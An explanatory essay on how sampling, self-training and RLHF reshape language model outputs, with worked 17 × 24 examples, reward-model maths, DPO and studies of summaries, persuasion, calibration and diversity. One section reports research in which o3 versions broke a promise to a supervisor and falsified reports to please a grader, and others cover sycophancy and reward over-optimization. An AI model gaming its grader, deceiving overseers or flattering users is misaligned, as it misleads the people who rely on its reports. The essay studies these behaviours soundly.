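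In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) define a measure that captures this difference. For N draws, it is the share of the writers' answers that the model gives at most 1/N of their probability in the data. In the example with 100 draws, the second model misses the 10 percent of solutions that are right. Chen and colleagues prove that keeping this share low is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work with an accurate score. In their experiments on a small graph-reasoning task, the share sometimes rose during training even as the KL divergence from the data kept falling. The share also predicted success with many draws better than the KL divergence did.

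Cross-entropy training tends to produce good coverage because log loss heavily penalizes a model for giving near-zero probability to text that people write. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can improve with less training data than a low loss requires, and that it need not get worse as texts grow longer. They assume that the training data contains good answers reasonably often. Coverage is hard to measure because nobody knows the true probability of a long text, so researchers usually use pass@k instead.

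### Training on the model's own output

Selected answers can also become training data for the next model. Whether this helps depends mostly on the selection.

Without selection, rare content disappears. Suppose a model writes 20 answers to 17 × 24, the next model learns the exact frequencies of those 20 answers and writes 20 of its own, and so on. The answer 428 has a 4 percent chance of being missing from the first batch, and an answer that goes missing never returns. Eventually only one answer is left, and it has a 40 percent chance of being 408, the correct one. Over many repetitions, average accuracy would stay at 40 percent, but each run would end with no variety. Real models also add new errors in each generation, so quality falls too.

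In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse in *Nature*. They trained a small language model over several generations, each on text generated by the one before it. The output lost the less common parts of the original data and eventually turned into nonsense. Keeping a tenth of the original text in each round greatly reduced the damage. Responding to an earlier version of this work, Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers normally add new text to their old data instead of replacing it. In their experiments, keeping the old data prevented collapse.

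Selecting which answers a model trains on can raise the average quality of its output. If developers keep only the correct answers to 17 × 24, a model that matches them is right every time. If they instead keep the most common answer from each set of 16 samples, the model is right 69 percent of the time, and further rounds of voting and training raise that figure. On a question where most writers make the same mistake, voting makes the mistake more common with each round.

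On difficult mathematics, the gains seem to outweigh this problem, at least over a limited amount of training. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) trained models using their own majority answers, without an answer key. Majority-vote accuracy rose by 2.4 to 3.3 points on four hard problem sets. Pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, rose by 4.8 to 16.7 points on the three math contests for which the paper reports it. The models solved some problems that they had failed in all 32 earlier attempts, so they had not merely become more confident in answers they already preferred, although the new answers may have had a small probability all along.

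Talwar and colleagues instead trained models toward their own sharpened distributions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 73.1 to 78.4 percent on MATH500 and from 35.9 to 41.0 percent on GPQA Diamond. The base version of that model began writing answers that were far too short, because every extra token makes a text less probable.

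## How reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds selection into the model, so there is no need to generate many answers to every question and keep the best. People compare the model's outputs, and further training makes the kind they prefer more probable. In the example worked out below, RLHF raises the chance of a right answer to 17 × 24 in a single draw from 40 to 83 percent. It can also help when the most common answer is wrong and a majority vote would fail.

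### From written examples to ratings

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, to write good answers to prompts. They then trained GPT-3 to predict these answers, using about 13,000 prompts and the usual cross-entropy loss, in a step called supervised fine-tuning, which is still a form of imitation.

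Next, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Most of the answers came from the model just trained on the written examples. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number for a whole answer instead of probabilities for the next token.

In the last step, the fine-tuned model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, and the reward model scored each answer. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusted the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring answers more probable, without anyone writing or rating more text.

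In the last step, the model writes its own answer and is trained on how that answer scores, with no human text to match. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give one reason for the change in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Cross-entropy loss doesn't distinguish an important error, such as a made-up fact, from a harmless one, such as a different choice of synonym. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

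Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1 limits a model at temperature 1 to its writers' average score. The proposition assumes that the model's probabilities match the writers', so it no longer applies after RLHF, which is meant to change those probabilities.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

Labelers say which answers they prefer, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

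P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and only their difference affects how often people choose A. If the rewards are equal, people choose A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose A 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88 percent.

To fit the reward model, the training software compares these probabilities with the labelers' choices. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the answer the labeler preferred. This is cross-entropy loss again, applied to a choice between two answers instead of among tokens. So the reward model also learns to imitate people, but it imitates their judgments rather than their writing.

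Suppose hurried labelers compare answers to 17 × 24. They choose 408 over any wrong answer 73 percent of the time and have no preference among the wrong ones. The fitted reward for 408 is then 1 higher than for the others. We can set the reward for 408 to 1 and the others to 0, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same number to every answer's reward changes neither the predicted choices nor the result of the later training. If the labelers always chose 408, the loss would keep falling as the reward gap grew, so no finite gap would fit perfectly.

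Real labelers often disagree, and those in the InstructGPT project agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also divided the labelers into five groups and tested reward models on a group whose choices were left out of training. The models predicted 69.6 percent of that group's choices, compared with 72.4 percent for the labelers they were trained on. The models had evidently learned preferences that most of the labelers shared, although one company had screened and instructed all of these labelers.

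### Reward minus a penalty for change

During reinforcement learning, the quantity to maximize is

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The starting model is usually the one trained on the written examples. The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the model's probabilities from those of the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from settling on a single kind of answer, and it keeps the model's outputs similar to those on which they fitted the reward model, whose scores may be meaningless for other kinds of output.

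For 17 × 24, the starting model is the faithful predictor and β is 0.5. The table compares three models by this measure, with the KL divergence in nats.

| Model | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 408 in 40% of answers (starting model) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Gives 408 in 83% of answers | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Always gives 408 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.54 |

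The model that is always right gets the highest reward, but the last few percent of accuracy add more to its penalty than to its reward. A short derivation shows that the model that is right 83 percent of the time has the highest possible reward minus penalty.

Write q₀(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y, q(y) for the trained model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The quantity to maximize is

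Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln [q(y)/q₀(y)]

The reward r(y) equals β times the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), so the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / (q₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The products q₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their sum, Z, gives a proper set of probabilities:

q*(y) = q₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of q*, the quantity to maximize becomes

β ln Z − β × KL(q ‖ q*)

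Training can't change Z, which depends only on the starting model and the rewards. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*. The best model is therefore q*, which gives each output a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(reward/β).

With a reward of 1 and β = 0.5, the multiplier for the right answer is exp(2), or 7.39. The weight of 408 becomes 0.40 × 7.39 = 2.96, and the total weight of the wrong answers stays at 0.60. The new probability of 408 is 2.96/3.56, or 83 percent. The probabilities of the wrong answers shrink in proportion, so 398 falls from 25 to 7 percent.

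Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as an update of beliefs. The starting model supplies the prior probabilities, and the reward serves as the evidence. In the example, the odds for 408 start at 2 to 3, and the evidence multiplies them by 7.39, to almost 5 to 1. A model makes the same kind of calculation when it infers from a list of sums whether the writer is careful, but the evidence there comes from the prompt instead of from raters.

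### When the starting model rarely gives the right answer

The multiplier depends on an answer's reward, not on how common the answer is, so RLHF is quite different from lowering the temperature. In the earlier question, 30 percent of writers are right, 50 percent share one mistake and 20 percent make another, so greedy decoding from the original model is always wrong. With the same reward and β, RLHF raises the probability of the right answer to 76 percent and lowers that of the shared mistake to 17 percent, so greedy decoding from the new model always gives the right answer.

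Lowering β strengthens the effect. The table shows how often the ideal model would be right for three starting points.

| β | Starts at 40% | Starts at 30%, behind a shared mistake | Starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 54% | 3 in a million |
| 0.5 | 83% | 76% | 7 in a million |
| 0.25 | 97% | 96% | 55 in a million |
| 0.1 | over 99% | over 99% | 2% |

If the starting model gives an answer zero probability, training leaves it at zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. *SAGE* (2026) uses the same multiplication to explain why training with automatic rewards explores only answers the starting model could already produce. As with repeated draws, training can also miss an answer whose starting probability is tiny.

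All of this assumes the raters know the right answer. If they share the common mistake and reward it, the mistake rises from 50 to 88 percent and the right answer falls to 7 percent.

The starting probabilities remain a factor in the formula, which partly supports the readers quoted in Astral Codex Ten who see later training as only an extra layer. But the other factor can be very large for a whole text. The larger of the two final summarizing models trained by Stiennon and colleagues had a KL divergence of 14 nats from its starting model, so a typical summary from the trained model was e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, times as probable as before. Spread over the 48 tokens that a summary could contain, that makes each token only about a third more probable, so small changes at each token can greatly change which texts the model is likely to produce.

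### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues turned the same formula around to simplify the procedure. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln [q*(y)/q₀(y)] + β ln Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two answers. The chance that a person prefers one answer to the other then depends only on how much training has changed each answer's probability. In the example, training has multiplied the probability of 408 by 2.08 and that of 398 by 0.28. Half the logarithm of the ratio between those factors is 1, which is the difference in reward.

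Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model itself to fit the labelers' choices, comparing the probability it gives each answer with the probability the original model gave. It needs no separate reward model, and the model doesn't have to write new answers during training. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as existing methods, including PPO. In theory it has the same optimum, so its advantage is mainly convenience.

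### Why the model can drop alternatives

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions being compared. Cross-entropy training minimizes the divergence from the data to the model, which is infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything that people write. RLHF minimizes the divergence in the other direction, from the model to the ideal q*. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on image generators, points out that an answer to which the trained model gives zero probability adds nothing to this second divergence, however probable it is under q*.

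In the example, the ideal model still gives 17 percent of its probability to wrong answers. A model that always answers 408 gives them none, so the divergence from the ideal model to this one, the direction used in cross-entropy training, is infinite. The divergence in the other direction is ln(1/0.83), or 0.18 nats. Multiplying it by β gives a penalty of 0.09, the difference between 0.63 and 0.54 in the earlier table.

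The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the first direction "mode covering", because the model has to spread its probability over everything in the target. It calls the second "mode seeking", because the model can concentrate on one good kind of answer and ignore the others. This works well for multiplication, where the other answers are wrong. But when the task is to end a story, the model can drop endings that readers would have liked almost as much.

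The direction of the KL divergence allows the trained model to drop answers but doesn't require it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the exact optimum gives some probability to every answer the starting model could produce. The pressure to drop answers comes from the reward term, because the average reward is highest when all the probability is on the best-scoring answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning to succeed.

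### How real training departs from the ideal

The derivation assumes the model can set its probabilities for each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that improves one answer also affects others. InstructGPT got worse at some standard tests of reading and translation during reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this decline by adding a third term to the objective, which rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text from its original training data. The version they released as InstructGPT included this term, so prediction remained part of its target.

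During training, the model also learns only from the answers it happens to write. In Stiennon and colleagues' reinforcement learning run, the model wrote a million summaries of roughly 273,000 posts, or fewer than four per post. A brilliant summary with a starting probability of one in a million would almost certainly never appear, so the reward model would never score it. It could still become more probable if training on other posts taught the model the same qualities. The 2 percent in the table is based on an optimizer that can find every answer.

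The outcome is also sensitive to β. In three otherwise similar runs by Stiennon and colleagues, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 and then 0.05 raised the KL divergence from 3.8 to 9.4 and 19.0 nats. In another test with an early reward model, light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse than the reward model predicted. Under the heaviest training, labelers tended to prefer summaries with lower scores. The formula gives the best trade-off for the reward used in it, but a fitted reward is only an estimate of what people want.

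### Recognizing quality that one cannot produce

A model trained on people's ratings can write better than the raters because rating and writing draw on different abilities. Cunningham attributes the difference to tacit knowledge, which people use when they judge but can't state. He compares it to memory, where people are much better at recognizing a word than recalling it. Many people can tell a moving speech from a dull one but couldn't write the moving one or explain what makes it work.

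One formal model treats a text as a list of features, each of which raises or lowers its quality. Suppose guests at a wedding like a toast 3 points more if it tells a story about the couple and 1 point less if it quotes a poem. The speakers believe that a poem helps, so their best toasts contain both and score 2. The same speakers, listening as guests, would rate other people's toasts accurately. A reward model fitted to enough of those ratings could estimate both effects. Reinforcement learning could then find the toast with a story and no poem, which scores 3, although imitating the speakers would never favor it.

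Cunningham thinks noise and specialization are enough to meet his weak, medium and strong standards, but that meeting the super-strong standard requires interpolation, better assumptions or tacit knowledge. He sees the same pattern in image generators, which were about as good as an average person at recognizing what is in a picture but far better at making one.

Pooling many people's judgments also helps. Stiennon and colleagues found that, on summaries several labelers had compared, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72 percent of the time, while the majority of three agreed 77 percent. A reward model fitted to tens of thousands of comparisons can average out individual mistakes in a similar way. As with votes on answers, averaging does not remove a bias that all the raters share.

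There is also decent evidence that reward models learn something about quality. When labelers made small edits to improve summaries, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8 percent of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1 percent of the time. When someone swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2 percent of the time. But raters can reward a good summary because they can check it against the post, and few could reliably reward a correct proof in research mathematics. Where raters can't tell good from bad, the model can't learn the difference from their ratings.

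### Summaries that raters preferred to the human ones

The first widely noticed result of this kind for language models came in 2020. Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts that ended with the poster's own short summary. They trained models to imitate these summaries, collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, and then applied reinforcement learning.

Labelers preferred the summaries of the larger RLHF model, with 6.7 billion parameters, to the human-written ones about 70 percent of the time. The figure was 61 percent for the smaller RLHF model, with 1.3 billion parameters, and 43 percent for a model ten times that size that had only learned to imitate. A perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 should be preferred about half the time, so the imitation model fell somewhat short, even though the researchers used greedy decoding, which they had found to work best. In this case,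 at least, picking the most likely token at each step wasn't enough to produce better summaries than the human writers did, but training on ratings was.

Some of the gain came from length. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries within the 48-token limit, and longer summaries can cover more. When length was controlled for, labelers still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65 percent of the time.

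Cunningham raises a more serious doubt about whether the Reddit users and the model were doing the same task. The labelers had detailed instructions about what makes a good summary, and the model trained on their judgments. The Reddit users had no such instructions and weren't paid to follow any. The labelers also judged how well a summary would serve someone who couldn't see the post, while Reddit users add their summaries to posts that everyone can see. Many of those users would probably have written better summaries if they had known the instructions.

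A second experiment in the same paper makes this doubt more plausible. The human summaries of news articles were bullet points from news sites, and labelers preferred a copy of each article's first three sentences, even though copying takes no superhuman skill. The researchers examined 20 cases where the copy had won by a wide margin. In 13 of them, the human summary left out a key point, often because its writer had assumed that readers had already seen the headline.

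So the 70 percent is good evidence that a model can beat the text it learned to imitate, by a standard that its writers weren't trying to meet. It is weaker evidence that the model could summarize better than a skilled person with the same instructions. To test that, Stiennon and colleagues would have needed to pay labelers to write many careful summaries, which they considered too expensive. Cunningham has the same reservation about a 2023 study by Lee and colleagues, in which people preferred an RLHF model's summaries to the human ones 80 percent of the time.

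### What the written examples contribute

Labelers preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The larger model surely knew more, but it had learned to continue text rather than to answer requests. The result shows that much of a base model's ability can go unused. The comparison included no human answers, so it isn't evidence that InstructGPT wrote better than its labelers.

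Ratings account for only part of the improvement. Ouyang and colleagues found that plain GPT-3 gave the worst answers and that a prompt containing a few good examples helped considerably. Supervised fine-tuning on the labelers' answers helped more, and reinforcement learning improved the results further. At 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 percent of the time and to GPT-3 with the example prompt 71 percent of the time. They preferred it to the model fine-tuned only on the labelers' answers about 73 percent of the time, and this last figure is the best measure of what the ratings added.

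The choice of examples mattered. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, each with about a million examples. The resulting models won only 27 and 30 percent of comparisons with the model trained on the labelers' 13,000 prompts. The public collections contained mostly questions with short, checkable answers, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing.

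Even in this supervised stage, the model that best predicted the labelers' answers did not write the best answers. The loss on held-out labeler answers began to rise after one pass through the examples, but the researchers trained for 16 passes because people's ratings of the model's answers kept improving.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) separated imitation from scoring more cleanly. The researchers took two Llama 3.1 models that could already hold a conversation and tried to make them better at changing people's political opinions. One method trained the models to imitate the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The other fitted a reward model to 56,283 conversations and used it to pick the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn.

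Imitating the best conversations moved opinions by an extra 0.26 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Choosing among candidate replies by their predicted effect added 2.32 points. A conversation can succeed because the listener was already wavering, so perhaps many of the examples weren't especially well argued. The reward model could learn from failed conversations as well as successful ones. Because the method was best-of-N selection, the experiment shows that scoring replies helps, but it doesn't test reinforcement learning. The gain was much smaller, about 0.63 points on average, for commercial models that already had extensive training after pretraining.

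### Models against debaters and fundraisers

When Cunningham reviewed the evidence in 2023, models were roughly as persuasive as average people, with no clear sign that they were better. That has changed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial models with people who persuade for sport or for a living. Unlike the Reddit users of 2020, these people knew what the task was and had good reasons to do it well.

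Participants stated their views on a British policy question, had a text conversation with a model or a person, and stated their views again. The people they talked to included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test with real money, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised them by 7 pence.

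The models' advantage came mostly from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human message length and writing speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practiced against them. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, whether or not the claims were accurate.

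We can't tell from the study how much of this is due to RLHF. The models were finished products, trained on written examples, ratings and other rewards in proportions that their developers don't publish, and the researchers also instructed them to provide a lot of information. The study didn't compare them with a base model or a version trained without the ratings. RLHF may have encouraged the long, dense answers that worked so well, since the reward models of 2020 already tended to score longer text higher. But a base model can also write quickly and at length. Only testing the same model before and after each stage of training could separate the effect of RLHF from what the base model could already do.

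## What human feedback makes worse

Training on ratings makes a model better by the raters' standard, but the raters can be wrong. In the earlier example, 30 percent of writers answer the question correctly and 50 percent make the same mistake. If raters give that mistake a reward of 1 and every other answer 0, the average reward equals the share of answers that contain the mistake. Lowering β increases that share and makes correct answers rarer.

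| β | Average reward | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 1% |

Anyone who watched only the reward would think the training was going well.

Raters can reward a bad answer even when they know better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that raters in a hurry may judge by superficial features, and that unsure raters still have to pick an answer. The reward model learns from these choices as if they were considered judgments.

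### When the score rises and quality falls

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage at which raising a reward model's score lowers the true reward. The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao and colleagues, 2022). Tracking people's opinions throughout training would have taken a huge number of ratings, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its choices and optimized language models against those. As optimization continued, the gold model's score for the output rose at first and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N sampling.

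For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fits the gold score:

R = d (a − b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks where ln d = a/b − 1 and returns to its starting value where ln d = a/b. Between those two points d grows by a factor of e, so the KL divergence grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, whatever the constants are. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the score would peak at a divergence of about 20 nats and lose all its gains by about 148.

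Direct preference optimization has the same problem, although it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits such methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for answer length, an obvious possible cause because raters tend to like long answers, did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

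Developers usually respond by stopping training early or using a larger KL penalty. That works if they can find the point where output quality peaks, which requires a better measure of quality than the one they train on. They can pay for new, more careful ratings of summaries, but they may have no better measure for a research proof that few people can check.

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is a familiar form of over-optimization. Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24 and adds "I think it's 398", and raters reward agreement. If the remark doesn't change the starting probabilities, training with β at 0.5 raises the probability of answering 398 from 25 to 71 percent and lowers the probability of the correct answer, 408, from 40 to 15 percent. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that RLHF can increase sycophancy. Raters who check the answer would discourage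 it.

### Learning what the grader rewards

A model trained on scores might learn to do the task, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, the model behaves the same way in both cases. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what different versions of OpenAI's o3 believed about their grader. The versions came from several points in one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training.

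To do this, they trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's said the reverse. None of the documents described how a model behaves, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could then complete its coding task only by using it.

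The early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. A similar gap appeared in a second test, about falsifying reports.

Højmark and colleagues also ran the experiment with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of coding tasks. When the grader's supposed preference conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership, later versions followed the grader's more often, on average, than earlier versions did. The results changed much less over training when the documents gave users and leadership conflicting preferences and didn't mention the grader, so the later versions probably weren't just better at absorbing documents.

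The two copies differ only in what they read, so the experiment is good evidence that the model's beliefs about the grader affect its behavior. It is weaker evidence about how large the effect is in normal use. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read anything, so the documents about finishing the task changed little, and the documents about a grader that rewards honesty caused nearly all of the difference. The trend also comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks.

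The experiment provides little evidence about human feedback in particular. The invented documents described an automatic code grader, and the training run was aimed at capabilities. Pleasing the grader could raise any kind of score, including people's ratings, but the experiment doesn't show that models learn this strategy as strongly from ratings.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

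A base model's probabilities can serve as a rough measure of how likely it is to be right. On a test split evenly between questions like 17 × 24 and questions where most people share a mistake, the faithful model's top answer has an average probability of 45 percent and is right half the time, so its confidence roughly matches its accuracy. If raters reward correct answers like 408 on the first kind of question and the shared mistake on the second, then with β at 0.5 the top answer's average probability rises to 86 percent, but it is still right only half the time. The training raises the accuracy of a single sampled answer from 35 to 45 percent but leaves the model badly calibrated.

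Unlike log loss, the average reward encourages the model to exaggerate its confidence, as the linear score in the section on cross-entropy does. The KL penalty limits the exaggeration but does not reward the model for matching its confidence to its accuracy.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report, the best-known early evidence, for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model: the base model, one trained further on example answers, and one that also had direct preference optimization. Only the last was badly calibrated. The paper's explanation is that direct preference optimization, unlike the training used for the other two, does not use a proper loss.

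Other work suggests that tuned models also have less stable confidence. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording of the question. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces part of the problem to the conversation format. Tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

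This damage is fairly easy to repair. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took a small Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained it to imitate its own correct answers and to evaluate them. Afterwards its confidence was off by only 3.4 percentage points on average. *BAS* (2026) adjusted the confidence that models reported, using their record on a set of trial questions, without changing the models themselves. The typical error on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fell from 60–90 points to the low single digits.

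The repaired Qwen3 model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones well, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. Its confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 88 percent of the time.

### Why answers grow alike

If raters prefer familiar answers, a model trained on their ratings can become repetitive on questions that have many good answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for this preference in 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection of ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt, and raters had judged them equally correct. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer to which a base model gave a higher probability, which suggests that they liked typical text for its own sake.

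The effect on training follows from the optimum formula. If the raters' reward is r(y) + α ln q₀(y), where r(y) is an answer's real quality, q₀(y) is its starting probability and α is the strength of the bias, the optimum becomes

q*(y) ∝ q₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r(y)/β)

Among equally good answers, training therefore raises each starting probability to a power above 1, much as power sampling does. Suppose the captain drowns in 55 percent of a base model's stories and survives in the rest, and both endings are equally good. If α is 0.5, close to the paper's estimates of 0.57 and 0.65, training raises the share of stories in which the captain drowns to 60 percent when β is 0.5, 77 percent when β is 0.1 and 90 percent when β is 0.05. A perfect reward model would not prevent this, because the bias is in the ratings.

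The same paper measured the variety in poems by one family of models, on a scale where 100 percent means the poems are completely unlike each other. The base model scored 45.4 percent. The score fell to 20.8 percent after training on example answers, and to 10.8 percent after direct preference optimization. Preference training roughly halved the remaining variety, but the larger loss came from the earlier training on example answers, which involved no preferences.

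In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that the point in post-training where variety disappears depends on the training data. They followed three lines of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish every stage, across 15 tasks.

| Line of Olmo 3 | After example answers | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
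| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (skips the first two stages) | – | – | 93% |

The figures show how much of the base model's variety in meaning remained after each stage. The Think line imitated the reasoning of only two other models and lost most of its variety at that stage. The Instruct line learned from more sources and kept more variety, but preference training then removed much of it. By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training on examples preserved variety and only direct preference optimization reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results: imitation can increase or reduce a model's variety, depending on the model and the examples.

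Losing variety is sometimes an improvement, because some of that variety comes from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10 percent of the loss of variety remained on one set of programming problems, but 83 percent remained on a test of following precise instructions. On TruthfulQA, the test built around popular misconceptions, taking a majority vote made every model less accurate, because the models' answers converged on the misconception.

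Different models also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and sampled 50 answers to each request from each model. It then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For the metaphor, most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

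These numbers need a baseline, because answers to the same request share a topic and a format and so look similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that between 20 and 32 percent of answer pairs with clearly different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But nobody collected human answers to the same requests. In the new sample, 80.5 percent of the models' metaphors for time compared it to a river, and people might do the same. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested. Neither study compared models before and after preference training, so neither shows how much of the similarity that training causes.

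Users can recover much of the lost variety by asking for it. Verbalized sampling is a prompt that requests, say, five jokes about coffee along with their probabilities. In creative writing it made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, and on the poems it restored about two thirds of the base model's variety. The probabilities may not matter much, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did no better than asking for all possible answers. Developers can also change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that favor rare but good answers or reward novelty directly. Jiang and colleagues want both kinds of remedy, since most users won't know which prompt to try.

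### Where the bland prose comes from

Chiang argues that AI writing is dull because the program averages other writers' choices, while Gwern blames the later training. Only Chiang's explanation predicts that the clichés in AI stories should be common in human writing.

Language models' stories aren't typical of what people write. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts as plain as "Write a story". Of these, 88.3 percent contained at least one of eleven words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara, and half contained a lighthouse. "Elias" was about 900 times as common as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. It was also rare in amateur fiction and on the web, so a model that wrote typical stories would hardly ever use the name.

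Hamilton and Mimno then searched the later training data of OLMo 3, the only one of the four models for which they could. The words appeared in 3.0 percent of the stories among the example answers, 8.0 percent of those in the preference data and 10.9 percent of those used for reinforcement learning. The trend suggests that preference training is a cause, but 10.9 percent is far below 88.3, and the researchers didn't retrain the model without these stories to test this. They speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and a lighthouse keeper is a safe alternative.

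Comparisons of style also support Gwern's explanation. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 produced the English closest to human writing overall. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarizes an earlier study by Reinhart and colleagues with a similar result. The tuned models in that study used present participle clauses two to five times as often as people did, and two versions of GPT-4o used words like "palpable" more than 100 times as often. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found less varied grammar and vocabulary in tuned models than in human news writing or base models, but the base models were older, which could explain part of their difference from the tuned ones.

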